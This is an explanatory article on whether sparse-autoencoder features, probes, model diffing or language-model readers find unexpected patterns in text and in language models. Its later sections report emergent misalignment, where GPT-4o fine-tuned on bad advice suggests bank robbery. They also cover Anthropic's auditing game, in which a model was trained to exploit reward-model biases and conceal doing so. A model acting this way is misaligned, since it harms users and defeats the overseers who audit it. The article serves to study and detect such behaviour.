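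Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock, or described embarrassing situations, tended to get more clicks. Those that asked the reader a direct question or described initiatives that help a community tended to get fewer. To test whether these concepts were new, Movva and colleagues compared them with five hypotheses from Batista and Ross, who had used a language model to generate hypotheses from the same headlines and had people check them. Those five predicted the better headline of a pair with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new concepts raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the original five.

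For the speeches, the comparison was with a list of 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, from a classic study by Gentzkow and colleagues. In a larger run that proposed 100 concepts, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained so after the regression controlled for the phrases. The concepts were also easier to interpret. The phrase list links "oil companies" to Democrats without showing whether the speakers supported or opposed them, while the corresponding feature's name specifies criticism.

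The 45 significant concepts are reliable predictors of a speaker's party, but some would teach a political scientist nothing new. One of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled the Senate in those years, and the majority party handles most of the scheduling, so this concept probably reflects which party was running the chamber. Another finding was that speakers who criticise the Republican leadership tend to be Democrats.

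### When a good feature guarantees a good name

Movva and colleagues also proved a small theorem about when the search can be trusted. It uses the separation score S, the difference between the average outcome of texts that have a property and the average outcome of texts that lack it. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / (share of texts without the property)

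S(feature) compares texts that activate the feature with texts that don't, and S(name) compares texts that contain the named concept with texts that don't. Precision and recall measure how often the feature and the concept occur together, one as a share of the texts that activate the feature and the other as a share of the texts that contain the concept. The denominator uses the share of texts without the concept or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. It is close to 1 because most features and concepts are rare.

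Suppose headlines that activate a feature win 62% of their comparisons and the others win 50%, so that S(feature) is 0.12. If precision and recall are both 0.95 and the named concept is missing from 90% of headlines, δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. The win rates of headlines with and without the concept must then differ by at least 0.06. If precision is only 0.79, δ rises to about 0.23, and the theorem no longer guarantees any difference.

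The second case is closer to practice. In one experiment on the reviews, GPT-4o wrote ten candidate names for each feature, and Movva and colleagues scored them by F1, an average of precision and recall that is never lower than the smaller of the two. Across features, the best name had a median score of 0.79 and the worst 0.53. On the headlines, 14 of the 15 significant concepts had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16. Unless the names for headline features are much more faithful than those for review features, the theorem is too weak to support these results, and the evidence for them is the held-out test.

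The same experiment showed that a poor name can hide a useful feature. One feature had the faithful name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which explained 10% of the variation in ratings. A vaguer name for the same feature, about a restaurant's attempt to respond to a problem, explained 0.3%, which was not significant, so nobody would have found the concept from that name alone. The more faithful name predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 features.

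Movva and colleagues also tested the method on known categories. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five categories and checked whether the method could recover those categories. It got two right, episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic hurricanes, and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York State routes for roads in the northeastern United States.

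### Preferences, proteins and photographs

Peng and colleagues describe a later study in which Movva's group applied the procedure to the human judgments that companies use to train chat models, where a person picks the better of two responses. Features of the responses predicted the choices, and some of the preferences were alarming. Toxic responses won unusually often, and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose. A developer might have thought to measure the effect of toxicity directly, but would have been less likely to think of checking sustainability.

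In biology, Adams and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. Some of the autoencoders' features predicted thermostability, how well a protein keeps its shape when heated. So far these links are hypotheses about how a protein's sequence determines its function. Working with images, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* that scientific archives hold hundreds of petabytes of data, in fields from genomics to ecology, that could contain patterns nobody has noticed.

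### Where one language model beats another

People usually compare two language models by benchmark scores or by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a body of text. Both reduce a very mixed collection of examples to one number. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, looked for the kinds of words that one model predicts better than another.

Tjuatja and Neubig's sparse autoencoder took as input a word in context, represented by 768 numbers from a separate language model, Longformer, and the probabilities that the two compared models gave to that word. It did not use either compared model's activations. Two numbers among 770 would hardly affect the reconstruction loss, so they scaled the probabilities up until they made up 70% of the input's size. With less weight on the probabilities, the features mixed words more probable under one model with words more probable under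 the other, while with more weight they grouped words that had nothing else in common.

The autoencoder learned 3,000 features from about 80 million words of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Tjuatja and Neubig looked at up to 50 of the words that activated each feature most strongly. They kept a feature if one model's probability was typically higher than the other's by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than e (about 2.7). They had first tried a standard significance test on the average difference, but it let through inconsistent features, where the supposedly better model did worse on many of the words. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed names for the features, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected the names by hand or discarded the feature.

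One feature collected phonetic spellings in old or informal texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would think to write a benchmark for predicting these, but the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, did it better than the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model usually gave such a word nearly five times the probability, though the typical gap was only three percentage points.

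Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for conversation made it worse at predicting text overall, raising its perplexity from 9.9 to 13.9. Yet the chat version was better at predicting 17 of the 26 features found by comparing the two, including "were" after "if you", exclamation marks after emotional statements, and commas before a name in dialogue. Comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size, which had almost equal perplexity, produced the most features.

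However, many of the features are dull. Some concern tabs, a large group, and others pick out standard notices from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Of the five features that favoured the smaller OLMo model, four describe the same references to illustrations and have identical scores. Tjuatja and Neubig also found that training runs started with different random numbers gave partly different features, and they suggest pooling several runs.

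A separate test used 500 texts written freely by each of the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models. It counted eight strings that the features had suggested would differ in frequency, four for each model. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction (p < 0.05), but only three met the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00625 for eight tests: tabs and "https", which Llama wrote more often, and commas, which OLMo wrote more often. Another prediction was that Llama would write more old-fashioned forms such as "to-morrow". None appeared in the first sample, but in 5,000 further texts from each model, Llama wrote "to-morrow" 20 times and OLMo never did.

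### Planning a rhyme

Besides looking for a pattern in new data, researchers can test a claim about a model's internal workings by changing the feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as they expected. Attribution graphs rely on this kind of test because a graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a dictionary of 30 million features. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features for saying "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".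 But they had wondered beforehand whether the model took these two steps, so the graph confirmed an idea they already had.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how a model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models produce one word at a time, the researchers expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit". To their surprise, the attribution graph led back to the line break, before the second line had begun, where features for words rhyming with "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

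To test this, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They made this change at each token in turn, and it affected the final word only at the line break. This is a demanding check because a crude disturbance that pushed the model towards "green" should also have worked at other positions.

Some interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. The way Lindsey and colleagues apply theirs guarantees that a change at one layer has the predicted direct effects on features in earlier layers, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's actual output. They also fixed the names and groupings of features before seeing the results of the interventions, which kept them from choosing names to fit those results.

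*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports finding features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the dictionary may lack features for the planned words, and the attribution graphs cannot distinguish the two. Across all the prompts tried, the researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. The paper calls its published cases existence proofs and acknowledges that their selection is biased. The rhyme result is solid evidence that the model sometimes plans, but it gives little idea of how often a graph will reveal something unexpected.

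### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, as summarised by Peng and colleagues, found that a language model added 36 and 59 by combining two sets of features. One set responded to the rough size of the problem, something near 40 plus something near 50. Another represented a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. This differs both from recalling a memorised answer and from the method people use on paper, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

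This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. An estimate that narrows the sum to a range of ten therefore leaves a single answer once the last digit is known, and finding that digit requires only the 6 and the 9.

Peng and colleagues use the case to argue that such routes are hard to predict. A researcher who expected the schoolbook method would have built a probe for "carries the 1".

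### Names a model recognises

Language models asked about people who don't exist sometimes invent facts and sometimes decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has an internal signal for recognising a name. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

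They then ran the names through Gemma Scope's ready-made sparse autoencoders and calculated a separation score for every feature in every layer. For a feature that might signal recognition, the score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. Each feature's final score was its lowest across the four types of name, so only features that worked for every type could score highly. A feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would get 0.1. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random text.

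Ferrando and colleagues found one feature for names the model knows and another for names it doesn't. The first is active on "Michael Jordan" and the second on "Michael Joordan", as well as on the invented film title "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Because they had selected these features from a very large pool, the pattern could have been due to chance, so they tested both on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the unknown-name feature was more active on these songs and the known-name feature was less active.

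They also changed the features in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about each type of name. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature affected refusals less overall, but it led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. As a control, they changed ten random features by the same amount. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

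Of these discoveries, this one depended least on working without labels. Ferrando and colleagues started with the idea of recognition, sorted names into known and unknown, and used those labels to choose the features. They could have trained a linear probe on the same lists. They did not know beforehand whether the same signal would work for both athletes and songs, or whether it was related to refusals. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so the features' effect on refusals suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

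### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight other subjects had the same effect. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

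The puzzle is that the concepts people would use for the training data, such as "insecure code", are so different from those they would use for the result, such as "evil". Wang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, looked for the missing concept by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 44 prompts, chosen because they tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculate how much each feature's average activity has changed.
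2. Rank the features by how much they rose. Out of 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues kept the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features and keep those that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of the answers become incoherent. This left ten.
4. Name the ten by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

The most powerful of the ten was a feature that Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. The second result is better evidence because step 3 had already selected features for causing misalignment, but not for undoing misalignment that a model had acquired through training.

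The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model examined, and it separated misaligned from aligned models well. Its activation sometimes rose during training before ordinary tests had found any misaligned answers. Once auditors have found such a feature, they can monitor it for early signs of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Someone who read enough of that reasoning could have arrived at the idea of a persona without a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning before it answers, so nobody could have found the persona this way in that model.

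A feature picked out because it became more active in a misaligned model might only describe the misalignment after the fact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model is trained, then testing their effect. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had also learned its features before any bad advice, from GPT-4o's pre-training text, but they needed the misaligned models to know which features to pick. The later paper also compares the persona directions with an equal number of random ones. This comparison is necessary because, under superposition, a direction that researchers take to mean one thing may overlap with many others, and pushing a model along almost any direction can disturb it.

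The persona finding has also held up outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers.

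Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open collection of pre-training text for the features that had these effects, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This makes it plausible that the models first learned the persona from ordinary human writing. To confirm this, someone would have to train a model without such stories and see whether bad advice still has the same effect.

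## Could probes or ordinary language models have made the same discoveries?

Probes might also have found some of the things discovered with features, such as the signal for unknown names. This weakens the idea that probes are for detection and features are for discovery. Researchers have also found unexpected things with plain probes, with language models that read text, and by subtracting one model's activations from another's.

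### How a probe can find something unexpected

A probe's label says which examples belong together, but it doesn't say why. During training, the probe settles on whatever pattern in the activations best separates the two groups, and that may be a pattern nobody had in mind. A researcher can find out what it is in four steps:

1. Train a probe on a broad label, such as "written by an AI" against "written by a person".
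2. Run the probe on fresh text that has nothing to do with the label, and rank the tokens by score.
3. Read the highest-scoring tokens, and also any labelled examples where the probe confidently disagrees with the label.
4. Guess what they have in common, and check the guess by counting how often it occurs in each group.

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose detection tests gave unfavorable results for features, worked through two cases of this kind. In both, they started with features and tried a probe later. The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, had first described the cases in an online post.

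One dataset mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the last token of each text, the only one their classifiers read, and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. The classifiers were partly detecting how the texts ended instead of who wrote them. The researchers then ran a logistic regression probe, trained on the same labels, over more than 2.5 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Most of the ten tokens with the highest average scores contained a full stop, so someone who read that list could have become suspicious of the final character without using a feature.

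The other dataset, CoLA, is a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from a dictionary of about a million features, was active on ungrammatical text. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, the researchers looked at those that activated this feature most strongly and found "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco." They also trained a logistic regression probe on CoLA's labels and looked at the sentences where it disagreed most confidently with those labels. They found the tobacco sentence again, along with "Susan hopes herself to sleep." Both lists suggest that some of the labels are wrong.

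To test this, they had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. The verdict contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of the sentences, which may overstate how many labels are wrong. When CoLA's creators asked five doctoral students in linguistics to rate sentences, the students' combined judgement differed from the labels only 13% of the time. Under the instructions that Subhash and Josh published in their post, faulty punctuation also counted as an error.

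One result still seemed to favour the single feature, which was right considerably more often than the probe on the sentences that, according to the vote, CoLA had mislabelled. Subhash and Josh's explanation was that a single feature lacks the capacity to fit wrong labels. But the test also favours any classifier that learned CoLA's labels less well, because a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong. The feature and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

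### Why the researchers changed their minds

The original title of the post asked what SAE probing was good for and answered "Absolutely something!" The post presented the two cases as the most interesting use of features for understanding data. Subhash and Josh later added a note at the top saying that their results were now "substantially more negative" and that plain probes had worked just as well on the cases that had excited them most. In a second post, they wrote that throughout the project, features had repeatedly looked promising until the two worked hard on a baseline and the advantage disappeared. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

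They still saw two advantages in features. Features were considerably easier to use, because the website Neuronpedia already lists them with descriptions. And a probe combines everything into one score, so its top-scoring texts may reveal only the strongest cue and not the second or third strongest. A researcher could remove the strongest cue, for instance by deleting final full stops, and retrain the probe, but this would find the cues one at a time.

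Features made it practical to check many datasets quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the best single feature for each of their 113 datasets and found several suspicious ones. One feature picked out headlines from the Obama years by their strings of numbers (AUC 0.78). In three datasets of news articles, another separated the classes almost perfectly, apparently by text length. But that feature's description mentions mathematical and programming notation, so the researchers still had to work out what it was responding to.

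The case for probes is also slightly weaker because Kantamneni and colleagues already knew what was wrong with the data when they ran the probes. This matters more for the full stops, where somebody has to think of running the probe on unrelated text, than for CoLA, where reading a classifier's confident errors is an obvious step.

### Asking a language model what differs

A language model can read two collections of text and describe how they differ, without features or any label beyond which collection each text came from. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that features do this better. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, noted which of its features were active anywhere in the text, and looked for features that were much more common in one collection than in the other. The differences they found were larger on average than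 those a language model proposed, and the language model used two to eight times as many tokens. In another test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the combinations, but whether a language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a better language-model method. Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so they did not come from rival groups. Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of replies, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues kept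 only groups in which at least 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. For the competing method, they used features much as Jiang and colleagues had.

They tested every hypothesis on 500 further prompts. Gemini judged which of the two replies showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did, without any information about which model the hypothesis favoured. Frequency is the share of prompts on which it chose a reply, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis. The study covered three pairs of models:

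| Models compared | Found by the language model | Found with features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter replies, invented facts | Harmful advice, a push for aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and more repetitive replies, invented facts | Shorter and more repetitive replies |
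| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer one | More tables, headings and mathematical notation in the newer one |

Overall, the methods were about equally accurate. The feature method did better on the two Gemini versions, with an average accuracy of 72% against the language model's 63%. Only the language model reported that the retrained Qwen wrote much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. It also tended to describe behaviour in more general terms. For example, it reported that the newer Gemini used tables to organise information, while the feature method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables in plain text. Neither method found much of interest. Three language models rated how interesting the hypotheses were from 1 to 5, and the averages were between 1.8 and 2.7.

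Both methods missed the assumption that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the retrained Gemma made this assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing it out. When they collected 200 replies from each model to each of these 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. The behaviour hardly appeared in the text, so reading the text could not reveal it. The features had the same limitation because they came from the reader model, not from Gemma. The study is good evidence that features have no general advantage for reading text, but it does not test what features of the audited model itself would have revealed.

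Another test did favour features. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) built pairs of collections from summaries of bills in the US Congress and planted differences between them. Health bills, for example, might be about mental health in one collection and the drug industry in the other. Each method proposed three hypotheses, and a language model scored them against the planted differences, giving 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for anything else. When the topics were balanced, a language model asked directly for hypotheses scored about 0.33, and the feature method of Movva and colleagues scored 0.56. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the collections, the language model fell to about 0.06 and the feature method to 0.39, only slightly above the 0.35 scored by a random baseline.

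Xu and colleagues then changed how they selected features, comparing texts only within the same topic and giving rare topics more weight. The score stayed between 0.70 and 0.73 in every condition. They could make these adjustments because each feature is a column of numbers, which a researcher can analyse with standard regression methods. A language model's overall impression is harder to correct in this way.

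### Subtracting one model from another

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the internals of the audited model without training a dictionary. They ran a model from before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, and took the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position they calculated:

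d = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

This is the difference-in-means method that Vennemeyer and colleagues used for praise, but here the two groups are the two models, so nobody has to label any text.

They turned the difference d into words in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and checked which words the model then favoured, and they added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so a person reading the training data would not have seen it. Inserting d into the prompt brought out "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added d while asking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with a cozy cat coffee.

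An agent based on GPT-5 then used these clues to guess what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models included some with false beliefs, some with bad advice in their training data, and some that were hiding a secret word. A language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject. Other agents could only chat with each model's versions from before and after fine-tuning.

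| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These models were unusually easy to read. All the texts in a narrow training set share a theme, and Minder and colleagues concluded that the models had overfitted, learning to lean towards the theme even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as training text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no trace. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues did not compare it with features. Even so, anyone who uses a dictionary to discover the theme of a narrowly trained model should now check whether subtraction would have revealed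 it too.

### What dictionaries miss or distort

Some concepts that a linear probe can detect have no matching feature. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network for physics data in which a linear probe predicted errors in estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' tests for that concept. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it could combine all 256 numbers in the activation and learn from labels.

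*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, so that the learned features could be checked against them. About 20 directions were active at a time. The most common was active in about one in 16 examples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, which suggests that a sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss rare concepts.

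A feature can also fail to respond where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on words starting with S, but not on "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. This happens because training penalizes the total strength of the active features. If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), the word "short" has the activation (1, 1). Two separate features, each with strength 1, reconstruct it at a total strength of 2. One feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it just as well at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The paper found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, and none of them matched a linear probe at identifying first letters.

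*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that responds to 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. An auditor could therefore be wrong to treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that a model was not deceiving anyone.

Absorption also produces features with more than one meaning, since the feature for "short" represents both the word and its first letter. Bussmann and colleagues, cited by Chanin and colleagues, trained a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing one and split a feature for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, one hypothesis based on features combined a fondness for aggressive business strategies with something irrelevant to a model's goals, the use of pronouns that refer back to earlier words.

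Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that the learned directions themselves are often substantially wrong, which is a deeper fault than a wrong name. They kept the directions and replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that chooses the features for each activation separately, but this did not fix the problem. Probes also failed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations.

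A convincing name does not prove that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so at most 36% of its squared length could lie outside the starting direction (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). On an automated test of how well names match features, these baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. A researcher could therefore find a well-named feature for a concept the model does not use. The risk is smaller when researchers test the named concept on separate data, as Movva and colleagues did, or change the feature and observe the output.

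### How much the simple methods depend on a starting point

A probe can lead to a discovery that its label does not contain. Defenders of features can reply that the probe still needs a label, and in Kantamneni and colleagues' two cases somebody had already collected and sorted the texts. But the discovery about full stops came from a label that covered only authorship. Broad labels like this are often easy to get. Minder and colleagues needed only to know which model each activation came from.

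Many discoveries made with features also started from a label. Movva and colleagues needed click rates to select headline features, Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into groups, and Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The dictionary added a way to divide one contrast into several named parts, such as surprise and embarrassment, which a single probe for successful headlines would have mixed together.

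The planned rhymes are a better example for the defenders. Lindsey and colleagues did not have two groups to compare, and they expected the model to improvise. Someone who already suspected planning could have trained a probe to predict the final word from the activation at the line break, but Lindsey and colleagues came to suspect it from the attribution graph.

The defenders also reply that a language model can propose only what it can read in the text. This is correct, and the retrained Gemma is a clear example, since its ordinary replies did not reveal the trait. But the argument does not favor features in studies of headlines or speeches, where everything of interest is in the text. The evidence from those studies is mixed. Movva and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found an advantage for features, while Kempf and colleagues found that a more careful language-model method performed about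 as well.

The reply is strongest when an auditor has a finished model, no earlier version to subtract, and no sign of the problem in the model's answers. A probe then has no obvious contrast to learn, and a language model has little to read. A dictionary could still give the auditor a list of concepts to check, but the one that matters may be rare, and Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mostly failed to recover rare concepts.

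## Did unsupervised features uncover the hidden objective in the blind audits?

In early 2025, Anthropic ran a test close to this situation, called an auditing game. Four teams of researchers received a model with a hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues but does not reveal when asked. The teams were not told the objective, and three of them found it. Two of the winning teams had sparse autoencoders, and at least one later paper credits the discovery to features. But the third winning team had no autoencoder, and all three had the model's training data, which included documents describing the flaw.

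### The model and the invented study

Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, so a chat model can learn to write what scores well instead of what users want. Anthropic trained a model to have an extreme version of this fault, which it called reward model sycophancy. The model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users would not want it.

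*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic first trained it to predict text that included invented documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly by a research group at the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of responses that advise users to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

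The model showed the remaining five biases, which served as a test because it had only read about them. A model that had merely picked up 47 habits would have no reason to show these five. The researchers also told the model about new preferences during a conversation, such as a preference for bullet points. It was more inclined to satisfy a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to someone else, such as a mathematician. Both results suggest that the model had learned a general goal.

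A quirk is one odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an onion soup, and the root cause is the objective that explains all the quirks. An auditor who listed a dozen quirks but missed the root cause would still lose.

### What each team could use

Sam Marks and colleagues described the game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A reader's notes on that paper list the access each team had. The results come from *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI about the work.

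| Team | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, could only send prompts | No | No |

The third team's win shows that an auditor could solve this game without features. The fourth team's loss is harder to interpret because that team lacked both the training data and the weights, and either could have made the difference. Most conditions also had only one team, so differences in skill could explain the results.

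Other accounts emphasize the training data. According to Maxim AI, all three winning teams found the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who include Marks, write that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access". *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) instead suggests that the teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. At most two teams can have done that, and the accounts are compatible if features led those teams to the documents.

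Suppose an auditor asks the model for a soup recipe and notices that it includes chocolate. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can look up which features were active when the model wrote that word, then read the training texts that activate those features most strongly. If the invented documents are among those texts, the auditor can read there that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The explanation would then come from a document that the feature helped the auditor find.

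An auditor might find the same documents without training a dictionary by searching for "recipes with unnecessary chocolate". Keyword search finds exact words, while semantic search compares embeddings to find passages with a similar meaning.

Marks later said that semantic search was a good baseline in the game. When a simple method does well, he said, people can conclude that the experiment was weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it had seemed, or that fewer tasks need interpretability at all. He put nearly all the weight on the second conclusion, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand by ordinary means than he and his colleagues had realised.

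Features still have an advantage over search, which needs a query. The list of active features comes from the model's own activations, so it may link a quirk to a document that the auditor would not have thought to look for. In this game, though, the quirks themselves were good queries because the documents described them one by one.

### An agent that could play more than once

Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore described an investigator agent, a language model with tools for auditing another model. It could chat with the audited model, search its training data and look up features. Under realistic conditions, it found the root cause in 13% of individual runs.

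Single runs often failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by having another agent start from the findings of many parallel runs. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that agent used ten randomly chosen reports.

If each report has a 13% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

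1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

So about 75% of the sets of ten should have contained a correct report, but the pooling agent won only 42% of the time. Even if it won only when the set contained a correct report, it must have lost with more than 40% of those sets (0.33 out of 0.75). Maxim AI gives the single-run rate as 10% to 13%, and even at 10%, about 65% of the sets should have contained a correct report.

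About four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of finding the right answer, would match the 42% success rate if somebody could always recognise that answer (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43). Recognising it was apparently a separate problem. Nine confident reports that blame something else may easily outweigh one that mentions a strange study from Oxford. In AuditBench the hard part was coming up with the right hypothesis, but in this game the agent often seems to have failed even when it already had the right one.

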